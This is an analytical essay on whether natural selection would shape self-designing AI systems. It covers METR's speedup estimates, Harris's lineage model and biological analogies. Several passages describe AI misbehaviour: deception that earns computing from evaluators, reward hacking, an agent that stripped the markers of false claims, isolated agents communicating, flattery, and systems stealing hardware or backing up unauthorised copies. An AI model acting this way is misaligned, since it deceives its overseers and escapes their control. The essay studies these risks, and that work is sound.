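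When AI does most of a job, the part people still do limits how much faster the whole job gets. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote 80% of its code, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the bottleneck. If AI did 80% of a job instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, the whole job would be five times faster, and making the AI better at its part could not speed it up further.

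The best outside estimate of speed comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

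These figures are very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's wider range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, and that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders also cannot verify much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

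In informal polls, Anthropic employees gave a far higher estimate, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things.

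METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. People therefore still influence which new models exist and which receive hardware. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of having an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Harris's tree of programs

Harris's model, published in April 2026, describes a later stage, in which programs design their successors without human help. It starts with a single program that may design any of several successors, each of which may do the same, so the possible programs form an infinite tree. Harris assumes that designs keep getting more complex and that no line returns to an earlier program, so he does not expect the population to reach the steady state that biological models often predict.

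Each program m has a probability Q_nm of designing a particular successor n. These probabilities follow from the program's code and the computer it runs on, and people do not control them. People do control the program's fitness, f_m, because they decide how much computing resource its successors get. If y_m(t) is the amount of computing that runs program m in generation t, the amount that runs n in the next generation is

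y_n(t+1) = Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

The right side has only one term because every program in a tree has a single parent. If m runs on 10 accelerators, has a fitness of 3 and designs n with a probability of 0.2, n gets 6 accelerators on average. The model tracks these averages and computes each program's share of the total.

Harris assumes nothing about the reasons for people's allocations. They might reward performance on a task or judge a system by talking to it. In either case, a program that often crashes before delivering a successor will have low fitness, and one that can never deliver a successor has a fitness of zero.

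### Why average fitness need not rise

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection seems to promise steady improvement. In a population without mutation, the average fitness f̄ changes from one generation to the next by

Δf̄ = Var(f) / f̄

where Var(f) is the variance in fitness, which measures how much members of the population differ. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness can only rise or stay the same. For example, if half of a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. The theorem predicts a rise of 0.5. The fitter half does leave three-quarters of the next generation, which brings the average to 2.5. Improvement stops once only the fittest of the original types remain, since nothing new can appear.

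The first term of the Price equation measures how selection changes the average of a trait, and the second measures how differences between parents and offspring change it. Fisher's fundamental theorem takes fitness as the trait and leaves out the second term. Biologists can sometimes ignore that term because mutations are rare, but when programs redesign themselves in every generation, it may be larger than the first.

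Harris's simplest counterexample is a single line of programs, each of which designs exactly one successor. Every generation contains only one kind of program, so the variance in fitness is zero and selection has no effect. Fitness then depends only on the designs, and it could halve with each generation and approach zero.

Harris acknowledges that it would be strange for an AI system to keep designing worse successors, but adds that a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards long-term success. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept weak agents in its archive for the same reason.

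Even in biology, mutation can prevent the fittest type from winning. Harris describes "survival of the flattest", in which a type does well because its mutated offspring are nearly as fit as it is. He treats fitness as height on a landscape where similar genotypes are close together. In a two-dimensional version of his formula, a peak of height 3 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports long-run growth of about 1.15 per generation. A peak of height 2 that is ten times as wide supports growth of 1.81, so the lower peak wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

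### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to the future of its lineage. Harris uses the lineage exponent, which measures the long-run growth of everything descended from the program. If Z(s) is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from 1, the exponent is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the constant growth factor per generation that would give the same long-run result.

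Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. People initially give both programs the same amount of computing power.

| Generation | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | B's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
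| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99.4% |

A triples once and then stays the same size, so its lineage exponent is 1. B's exponent is 2. The people who allocate computing power only have to reward each generation according to its own fitness. They don't need to foresee any of this.

However, they have to keep B running through its weak first generation. A company that kept only the leading lineage after one round would choose A and never see what B's successors could do. In the model, a lineage can recover from a tiny share of the total, but a large AI model cannot run on a fraction of an accelerator.

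A descendant's lineage exponent can be lower than its parent's but not higher, because the parent's lineage includes the descendant's and so must grow at least as fast in the long run. Some lineages have no single exponent, for example if their fitness alternates between 1 and 2 for longer and longer periods. For these, Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent. One part of the population is certain to take over if its lineages stay separate from the rest and its lower exponent is greater than the upper exponent of everything else.

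Two lines with equal exponents can have different outcomes. For example, if one line always has a fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of t/(t + 1) in generation t, both exponents are 1, but the second line shrinks in proportion to 1/t and dies out.

### How all but one line disappears

Harris uses a binary tree to show how this affects a whole population. Each program designs either a fitter or a less fit successor, with equal probability. The first program has a fitness of 1. The first redesign raises or lowers fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8, and so on, so fitness always stays between 0 and 2.

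Because the steps shrink so quickly, a line can never fully recover from a redesign that lowers its fitness. If the first redesign lowers fitness to 0.5, even an unbroken series of improvements (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on) can only raise it towards 1. The lineage exponent in this tree equals the highest fitness that a program's descendants can approach. It is 2 for any program whose line has improved at every redesign and lower for every other program.

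| Generation | Descendants of the better first design | Descendants of the better design twice in a row | The program that has improved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 52.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 96% | 63% | 17% |

The percentages are shares of all computing. By the fourth generation, the descendants of the worse first design have only 4%. In time, the programs that went wrong at the second step also disappear, then those that went wrong at the third, and so on. In the very long run, only the line that always improves has surviving descendants.

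The values in the last column fall because most programs at any moment result from a recent bad design choice, and selection has not yet removed them. A successful population of self-designing AI systems could therefore consist mainly of systems whose lineages will die out.

Winnowing also requires many alternatives to run at once. A company that trained one successor at a time would follow a single random path through the tree, with an even chance of picking the worse of two designs at each step. It could avoid this by testing both designs before choosing, but then it would be selecting among candidates, and the result would depend on the quality of the test.

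### Locked copies

Harris considers two conditions that might make fitness rise reliably. The weaker, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. If the highest fitness of any reachable program is f*, the long-run geometric mean of the population's average fitness is then at least η times f*. With an η of 0.1 and an f* of 5, this lower bound is only 0.5. Even under this condition, average fitness can rise and fall forever.

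The stronger condition is η-locking. There must be a fixed η greater than zero such that every program has a probability of at least η of designing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies of itself, with certainty. If fitness also has a finite upper limit and f* is the highest fitness that programs in the tree reach or approach, two results follow:

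- The population's average fitness converges to f*.
- The share of programs with a fitness within any chosen distance of f*, however small, converges to 100%.

The proof compares growth rates. Suppose f* is 2, η is 0.1, and the threshold is 1.9. Eventually some program has a fitness above the threshold, say 1.95, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 in every generation. Everything other than locked copies above the threshold multiplies by at most 1.9. This is true by definition for programs at or below the threshold. Unlocked programs above it lose at least a tenth of their successors to the locked group, so the remainder multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked copies above the threshold must therefore take over, and the same argument works for thresholds arbitrarily close to 2.

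Under the theorem, this can still happen slowly. If the two groups in the example grew by factors of 1.95 and 1.9 per generation, the ratio of their sizes would take about 89 generations to increase tenfold. Locked programs no longer produce new designs, so as they come to dominate the population, new designs can come only from the shrinking share of programs that are unlocked.

Without locking, fitness may fall to zero, as in the single line, or keep oscillating. Locking isn't enough if fitness has no upper limit. Harris describes a line of programs whose fitness rises extremely fast. Suppose each program makes locked copies 10% of the time, designs a far fitter program 1% of the time and produces a useless one the other 89% of the time. Each new fittest program outgrows all the older locked copies, so almost 89% of the population can be useless in every generation, even as average fitness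 rises without limit.

AI companies already have something like the first step of locking, because they can keep old weights and run them again. But Harris's condition also requires the copy to remain as fit as it was. A language model from 2024 can run exactly as it did then, yet few customers would choose it over a newer one. Keeping an old copy protects a company against losing a good design but does not guarantee that the design will keep spreading.

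### Usefulness to people

The amount of computing people allocate to a program may not match how useful it is to them. Harris calls this usefulness "utility" and assumes that total utility is the sum of what each running program contributes. Programs of the same fitness can differ in utility, but each level of fitness f has an average utility μ(f).

If η-locking holds, fitness has an upper limit, and μ is continuous and bounded, then expected utility converges to μ(f*), the average utility of programs at the highest fitness. This is reassuring only if the fittest programs are useful. If people allocate computing power to the systems that please them most, and those systems give bad advice, expected utility will converge to the utility of systems that give bad advice.

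Rare disasters can also overturn the result. Suppose that 99.9% of running programs each contribute 1 unit of benefit and the other 0.1% each cause 1 million units of harm. Average utility is then 0.999 − 1,000, or about −999. Making the harmful programs rare enough solves the problem if the harm each can cause has a limit, but without a limit, average utility can be catastrophic even when nearly every program is close to maximum fitness.

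### When deception adds to fitness

Harris also considers a case in which fitness has two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the system:

f = f_C + f_D

He assumes that programs inherit capability and deception independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and with an upper limit on fitness, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both converge to their maximum. If capability can contribute at most 5 and deception at most 3, the highest possible fitness is 8, and only a program with the maximum of both can reach it. Selection for capability therefore does not displace deception.

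How quickly deception spreads depends heavily on the size of the reward. A fully deceptive program with a fitness of 8 grows 1.6 times as fast as an equally capable honest one with a fitness of 5, so it would go from 1% of a two-type population to half in about ten generations. If deception added only 0.1 to fitness, the same change would take about 232 generations.

Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. At six generations a year, the larger advantage would take less than two years to spread and the smaller one almost 40 years. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured f_D and successive models from one company are not a large competing population.

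The result also depends on deception having no downside. A program with limited time might have to choose between solving a problem and making a wrong answer look right. If an hour spent solving the problem adds more fitness than an hour of deception, selection will favour honest work. Frequent detection could also make f_D negative. Harris's result is therefore best read as a warning about evaluators who reward deception without noticing it.

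To remedy this, he suggests allocating computing according to objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. Systems might still exploit flaws in the task, a problem known as reward hacking. But selection would no longer specifically favor deceiving human evaluators, because their opinions would not affect fitness.

### If programs communicate and adapt

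Harris says his model is extremely simplified. Programs in it do not communicate, form coalitions, or change how they design successors in response to other programs or to people. Real agents already do communicate. In the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The finding that fitness need not rise still holds if programs can interact. Harris proved it with an example, and a model that allows interaction would still include that example as a special case. Comparing lineages by their long-run growth also remains valid, since this only requires adding up each program's descendants.

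The convergence theorem no longer holds, because it requires a locked copy's fitness to stay constant. Suppose one type of trading program profits by exploiting a second, the second exploits a third, and the third exploits the first. Each becomes less successful as its victims become rare, so the three can rise and fall in turn without average fitness ever settling. Locking would preserve all three types, but the success of each would still depend on how common its victims were.

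The results on utility and deception rely on that theorem, so they become weaker too. Selection would still favour deception whenever it gained a system more computing power. But evaluators could learn from past deceptions, and deceptive systems could learn from being caught, so we could no longer predict that deception would reach its maximum.

Harris's binary tree also excludes designs that combine code from several parents. If designs could do this, one design could belong to several lineages, so the lineages' shares could add up to more than 100%. The work of a losing lineage could also survive in other designs.

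### If people lose control of hardware

The equations do not depend on who allocates the computing. If AI systems rented or stole their own accelerators, f would be the amount they obtained, and all the theorems would hold under the same conditions. The practical advice would no longer apply, because nobody could cap fitness or choose objective criteria. Deception might still help AI systems get computing, but its targets would be server owners and customers.

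People could also lose some control while still owning every chip. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached people. These safety checks do not decide which models get computing power. But a company with that many agents might well let AI systems judge new designs and assign them hardware.

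If AI systems designed their own successors, Harris's separation between design and fitness would no longer hold. The programs in the tree would influence fitness (f) as well as design (Q), and a lineage could gain by favouring its own successors when it evaluated them. Fitness could rise to its maximum even if no one outside the lineage considered the programs any better. The upper limit on fitness would also be harder to rely on, unless people enforced it separately.

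At present, people also influence Q, so the separation fails in a more reassuring way. Engineers can reject a bad design before it runs, which makes a long decline like the one in Harris's single line unlikely.

### If the objective criteria are open to gaming

Harris's theorems would still hold if programs gamed an objective test, because he does not claim that such tests are immune to gaming. Fitness would still converge to its maximum under η-locking, but the programs that reached it might be those best at exploiting the test. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers of false claims had no human evaluator to deceive, but its score still falsely indicated success.

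A test can also accurately measure performance on the tasks it contains and still be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of benchmark results. Allocating computing by that index would still have favoured more capable models, but would have selected for usefulness at work only indirectly.

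People can reward tact, or notice that a technically correct answer misses the point, but a system can gain by manipulating their judgment. Purely objective criteria would remove that gain, along with selection for any good quality they did not measure. A company could use automatic tests to decide how much computing a lineage gets and let people veto systems for dishonesty or dangerous behaviour. In Harris's terms, a persuasive system could then still gain by avoiding a veto, but it could not get extra computing by persuading its evaluators.

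## Which other features of living things are missing in AI systems?

Harris's programs differ from organisms mainly in how new variants arise. AI systems also differ from organisms in how accurately they are copied, how many lineages compete, what happens when they stop running, and how easily traits can pass between lineages. Some of these differences weaken selection and others strengthen it.

### Copying and the error threshold

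Organisms can evolve partly because their copying is imperfect. According to Boudry and Friederich, the basic copying of DNA gets about one unit in 100,000 wrong. Proofreading and repair then reduce this to at most about one in ten billion in the cells of plants and animals. Selection would eventually run out of variants if there were no errors, and it could not preserve the good ones if there were too many.

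In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many errors are too many. Suppose that the best sequence in a population has L units and that each copy gets any one unit wrong with probability u. The share of copies without errors is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). If the best sequence makes σ times as many copies as its mutants do, it can maintain itself only if

σe^(−uL) > 1, or equivalently uL < ln σ

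This limit is called the error threshold. Beyond it, the best sequence loses more copies to mutation than its advantage can replace.

Poliovirus has about 7,500 units in its genome and miscopies very roughly one in 10,000. That makes 0.75 errors per copy, so about 47% of copies are perfect, and the best sequence needs a σ of at least 2.1. If the error rate were four times as high, only 5% of copies would be perfect, and σ would have to be 20. In 2001 Shane Crotty, Craig Cameron and Raul Andino used the drug ribavirin to raise poliovirus's mutation rate 9.7-fold, and the viral genomes lost 99.3% of their ability to infect cells. Biologists disagree about whether this was Eigen's threshold or just the death of badly damaged mutants, but poliovirus clearly can't tolerate many more errors.

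The threshold also limits the length of a genome. At poliovirus's error rate, even a σ of 10 would allow only about 23,000 units. The weights file of a trillion-weight model has 8 trillion bits, so by the same formula its copying error rate would have to be below one in about 3.5 trillion bits.

Computers can easily do better than this because they check their copies. A checksum is a short number calculated from the whole file. If a copy's checksum differs from the original's, the computer discards the copy and makes another. With a common 256-bit checksum, the chance that a randomly damaged copy passes the check is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

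Accurate copying helps selection because a lineage need not lose a good design to mutation, however long the file is. But it also removes the source of variation that organisms rely on, so AI systems can evolve only if their differences come from somewhere else.

### Yudkowsky's argument against evolving machines

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that replication and competition are not enough to produce much evolution. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had claimed that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure there would be. The selection term in the Price equation is a covariance, so it is small if the competitors barely differ, even when a trait is perfectly correlated with reproduction.

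One of his examples was nanodevices, hypothetical microscopic machines that build copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting their instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A device built with a mistake would not normally pass it on, because its offspring would receive the original instructions.

Yudkowsky allowed for an exception that resembles a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. A badly built robot arm might build arms with the same fault. He imagined a fault that let a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. About 266 doublings would turn one device into 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. By then, the faster line would be only about 0.0002% larger than a normal line that started at the same time.

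Corporations vary much more among themselves than nanodevices do, but they pass on their characteristics poorly. Yudkowsky argued that if a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations, whereas he estimated that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. He therefore attributed the complex features of corporations mainly to human intelligence and thought bankruptcy added only a little information. Similarly, choosing the best of 16 candidate AI models supplies at most 4 bits of information (log₂ 16), while engineers supply the code and data that make the candidates work.

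His conclusion was about complex adaptations, which need many rounds of selection. A commenter on the essay replied that one round could cause serious harm. If nanodevices kept copying themselves until a separate circuit stopped them, a single mutation that disabled the circuit could start exponential growth without creating any new structure. Open-weight models are similar, since removing a model's refusals is far easier than building a capable model.

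The argument about variation also assumes that nobody modifies the copies. A checksum shows whether a file matches the original, but the file's owner can still fine-tune the model and create a checksum for the new file. Developers can also change an agent's prompt, and an agent can add to its own memory. Biologists call the inheritance of learned traits Lamarckian, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* applies the term to AI systems that pass on what they learned. *Instrumental succession* makes the same comparison for a model's initial training, in which the model picks up common human habits of expression. There, however, the model inherits what people learned rather than what an earlier model learned.

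These changes are much larger than the ones in Yudkowsky's example, and they can greatly affect how many people use a model. His argument therefore applies well to a closed model whose owner runs identical copies and saves nothing they learn, but poorly to open-weight models and agents with lasting memories.

Engineers can also add random mutations to AI systems on purpose, and choose the mutation rate. In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) says that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because training pushes models towards the same optimum. He randomly altered the coefficients of a population of simple models and let the changes accumulate. This made the average model worse, but when the problem the models had to solve changed unpredictably, one of the mutants was the best model about 80% of the time. The method worked best when the models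 mutated about as fast as the problem changed. Kruijssen tested it on artificial linear regression problems, so it may not work for large language models.

### Do faulty chips cause mutations?

Checksums protect a file during copying, but they do not detect errors in the calculations that produced it. Hardware sometimes returns a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists radiation, ageing components and manufacturing defects among the causes, and notes that these errors can get past the hardware's error-correcting codes. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that such an error occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

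*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both, so that any difference had to come from the faults. In the worst case, the errors altered the gradient, the correction that training makes at each step, by 5.1%. The weights of the paired models gradually drifted apart, even though their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, stayed almost identical.

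One faulty machine made no errors for 450 training steps. Its model then drifted about as fast as most of the others, even though the machines differed greatly in how often they made errors and how large the errors were. Ma and colleagues suggest that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then largely determines how the model drifts.

They also fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions. On one reading test, most models trained on faulty machines differed from the healthy machine's model on at most about 6% of questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers. However, one faulty machine produced a model that got every question wrong, because a large error occurred too near the end of training for the model to recover.

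The effect of an error depends on when and where it occurs. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that faults in calculating which earlier words a model attends to did more lasting damage, while faults elsewhere caused larger but briefer disturbances. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that the cumulative effect of permanent hardware defects is still poorly understood.

These errors are probably AI's closest equivalent to natural mutations. They are heritable because once a developer saves the weights, checksums protect the damaged values as reliably as the correct ones. But they add little to the variation that selection can act on. Ordinary randomness in training produces about as much variation, fine-tuning can produce far more, and a developer would normally discard a model that answers every question wrongly.

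Errors in calculation are also harder to detect than errors in copying. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on the calculations themselves and found the checksums unreliable. They think the best solution may be to repeat some of the work on another machine and compare the results.

### Twenty lineages or a million agents

As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than about 1/N, where N is the number of competitors. This is because chance alone typically takes on the order of N generations to make a variant universal or eliminate it, while selection with an advantage of s takes on the order of 1/s generations. With 20 model lineages, chance therefore mostly determines whether a variant with an advantage of less than about 5% spreads or disappears.

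The Moran process makes this more precise. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes it as a simple model of selection in finite populations. At each step, one individual dies at random, and a newborn takes its place. The fitter an individual is, the more likely it is to be the parent. If a single new variant has r times the fitness of the others, and no further mutations occur, its chance of eventually taking over is

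(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

| Advantage of the new variant | Chance of taking over among 20 | Chance of taking over among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 2.9% | Practically zero |
| None | 5% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |

Among 20 lineages, a variant with no advantage has a 5% chance of taking over. A 5% advantage raises that chance to only 7.6%, and a 5% disadvantage lowers it to 2.9%, so the fact that one lineage displaced the rest is weak evidence that it was better. In a population of a million, a variant with a 5% advantage is almost 48,000 times as likely to take over as one with no advantage. Most variants with an advantage still disappear while they are rare, but a variant that spreads is very likely to be better than those it replaces.

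Even a few lineages can undergo strong selection if they differ enough, and customers may well prefer one model to another by much more than 5%. Counting the millions of accelerators instead of the lineages would overstate the number of independent decisions. If five companies each choose one model for their entire fleets, there are only five such decisions, and a mistake in any of them affects a large part of the population. Biologists similarly distinguish the number of animals from the "effective" population size, which can be far smaller.

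Running agents are much more numerous, so chance matters less, but their differences may not be inherited. Animal breeders estimate the effect of one generation of selection with the equation

R = h²S

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, predicts how much selection changes a population's average in one generation, R. S is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population, and the heritability, h², is the share of this difference that appears in the next generation. Suppose the agents that users keep score 10 points above average on some task. If developers start each new agent from the same weights and prompt, h² is zero and the average does not change, even with a million agents. If agents pass on notes that preserve 2% of the difference, the average rises by 0.2 points per generation, or 10 points after 50 generations. Giving agents a lasting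 memory could therefore affect their evolution more than running many more of them.

### Death, backups and simultaneous updates

Death makes room for new variants. Yudkowsky argued that limited resources produce sustained evolution only if a substantial part of the population keeps dying, since otherwise reproduction stops when the resources run out. AI systems easily meet this condition because operators constantly replace software and many agents run for only minutes. However, an AI system that stops running is not necessarily lost permanently.

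Among living things, plants come closest to having backups that can restore old versions. In 2005 researchers in Israel germinated a date palm seed that was about 2,000 years old. Seeds that lie dormant in the soil slow evolution, because they reintroduce older variants into a population that has since changed. Backups of AI systems can have a stronger effect. Suppose a trait gives AI systems a 10% advantage, but in each generation operators replace 10% of all systems with a version saved before the trait appeared. While the trait is rare, its share is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 each generation, so it slowly disappears despite its advantage.

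A company can also undo a change everywhere at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then restored the previous version within days. Users who tested the update before its release had seemed to like it, so selection by users might have spread the flattery further. OpenAI could withdraw the update without waiting for less flattering models to outcompete it.

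Simultaneous updates weaken selection because they leave no variants to select among. They also let a mistake spread much faster than a mutation could. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A population running different versions would have been less vulnerable, just as a genetically varied crop is less likely to be wiped out by one disease.

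None of this works well for copies outside a company's control. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restore an older version on other people's computers, so variants there can persist and accumulate changes. Unauthorised copies could also back themselves up and recover after every running copy is lost.

Frequent death can also prevent evolution if every replacement comes from the same original. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes software copies of human brains that would start with the motives of a saved version, which people could test thoroughly. To keep their values from diverging with experience, the copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time. A chatbot that starts each conversation from the same weights and keeps nothing afterwards already works in much the same way.

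### Borrowing from unrelated systems

Animals inherit nearly all their genes from their parents, but AI systems can also acquire code from unrelated systems, which Müller and colleagues compare to gene transfer among bacteria. A developer can also take a rival's published data, prompts and written instructions for a skill, all of which can work with models that have nothing else in common.

Weights are less portable than code or instructions. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues also mention adapters and model merges. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, and it normally fits only the base model it was trained for. To merge two models, a developer may average their weights, which works best if both are fine-tuned versions of the same base, because weights in corresponding positions have different functions in unrelated models.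 Exchanging weights is therefore more like sex, which usually requires members of the same species, while exchanging code or instructions is more like gene transfer among bacteria. Kruijssen notes that models do not typically produce offspring by combining their parameters, though there are exceptions.

Borrowing between lineages can greatly speed up improvement. Suppose one lineage acquires a change that raises fitness by 10%, and another acquires a different change with the same benefit. Without exchange, the two lineages compete, and one of the changes may be lost. If a developer can combine the changes and their effects multiply, the resulting design is 21% fitter than the original.

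However, exchange reduces the lasting advantage of the lineage that made the discovery. If two lineages start at the same size and an improvement makes one grow 10% more per generation, it will be about 2.6 times as large as the other after ten generations. If the other lineage copies the improvement after one generation, the lead stays at 10%. Sharing therefore weakens selection among whole models, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but selection can still act strongly on the parts that developers copy.

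A part can even spread while harming the systems that contain it. Plasmids are small loops of DNA that pass from one bacterium to another, and some persist although they slow their hosts' growth. Suppose a file of instructions makes agents 5% less likely to stay in use, but in each generation, for every 100 surviving agents that have the file, developers copy it into 10 others. The number of agents with the file grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045 each generation. Developers might copy it because it is well written or easy to find, even though agents work better without it. Someone who looked only at lineages of models would miss this kind of selection.

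### Could AI systems keep their goals unchanged?

Unlike organisms, AI systems might be able to compare themselves with a stored copy of an ancestor and correct any differences in their goals. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

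They point out that human institutions change partly because their members die and are succeeded by people with somewhat different values. An institution run by AI could instead store a complete description of its goals, or whole AI systems that had them, in many places, and use error correction to repair random damage. If it faced a new question, it could run an old copy of a system to see how that copy would decide. The copies could also check whether newer systems still pursued the original goals.

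With enough copies, random damage is extremely unlikely to last. Suppose each bit of a stored file has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a computer compares all the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. The table shows how long an 8-trillion-bit file would typically last before a single wrong bit became permanent.

| Copies | Typical time until the first permanent error |
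|---|---|
| 3 | One year (about 24 wrong bits at the first comparison) |
| 5 | 12,500 years |
| 7 | 3.6 billion years |

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A fault in the software that compares them, a war, or someone with access to every site could damage all of them together. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt the stability they describe. They expect an institution to last this long only if it is powerful enough to defend itself, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers support it.

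Preserving an AI system's files does not necessarily preserve its goals. In current language models, dispositions are spread through the same weights as knowledge, so training a model on new facts can also change how it behaves. A developer could avoid this by never retraining the model, but its knowledge would become outdated. Protecting only the goals might be enough if a system stored them in a separate part that learning did not affect, but current language models have no such part.

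The meaning of a goal may also change while its wording stays the same. The United States Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, but courts now use those words to forbid punishments that were common then. An AI system told to protect "people" might have to decide whether a software copy of a human brain counts. It could consult an older version of itself, but that version might not understand the new situation, or its answer might depend on how the newer system described the situation. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen object more generally that error correction in software cannot control everything the machinery does to its surroundings.

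If a lineage's goals stayed fixed, selection could still change its abilities but not its goals. Other lineages, however, might have different goals or let theirs change. If a lineage used 5% of its hardware to preserve and check its goals, while its rivals used all of theirs for growth with the same efficiency, its size relative to theirs would halve in about 14 generations. Selection would then favour the rivals unless stable goals brought some benefit, such as making the lineage easier to trust. Lock-in therefore depends heavily on a dominant institution that could stop such rivals from growing.

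## Would selection take over if AI systems ran their own supply chain?

People make the chips that AI systems run on, so people can decide which systems get more of them. AI systems would no longer depend on human labour if they and their robots could run the whole supply chain. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed this self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died.

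In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres just to keep the existing AI systems running. To expand, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. In the long run they would also have to replace materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

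The definition of self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems might know how to run power stations, but if people still ran every station and then died, the systems might not get robots to the sites in time. An AI population could also be self-sufficient while people still owned every factory and decided what it made.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on whether a machine could build a copy of itself. One common objection was that the machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, explain how his design avoids this. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape:

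1. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for, and throws it back if not.
2. It joins the right parts together until it has built a body like its own.
3. It copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape.
4. It switches the new machine on.

Von Neumann's machine uses its tape first as instructions and then as something to copy, so the tape does not have to contain a description of itself. Cells use DNA in the same two ways. As with Yudkowsky's nanodevices, a parent does not pass on damage to its body, because it builds its offspring from the instructions on the tape. But if the tape changes, every later generation inherits the change. Von Neumann did little work on whether a line of such machines could improve.

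He later worked out a more rigorous version on a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern in such a grid could build a copy of itself.

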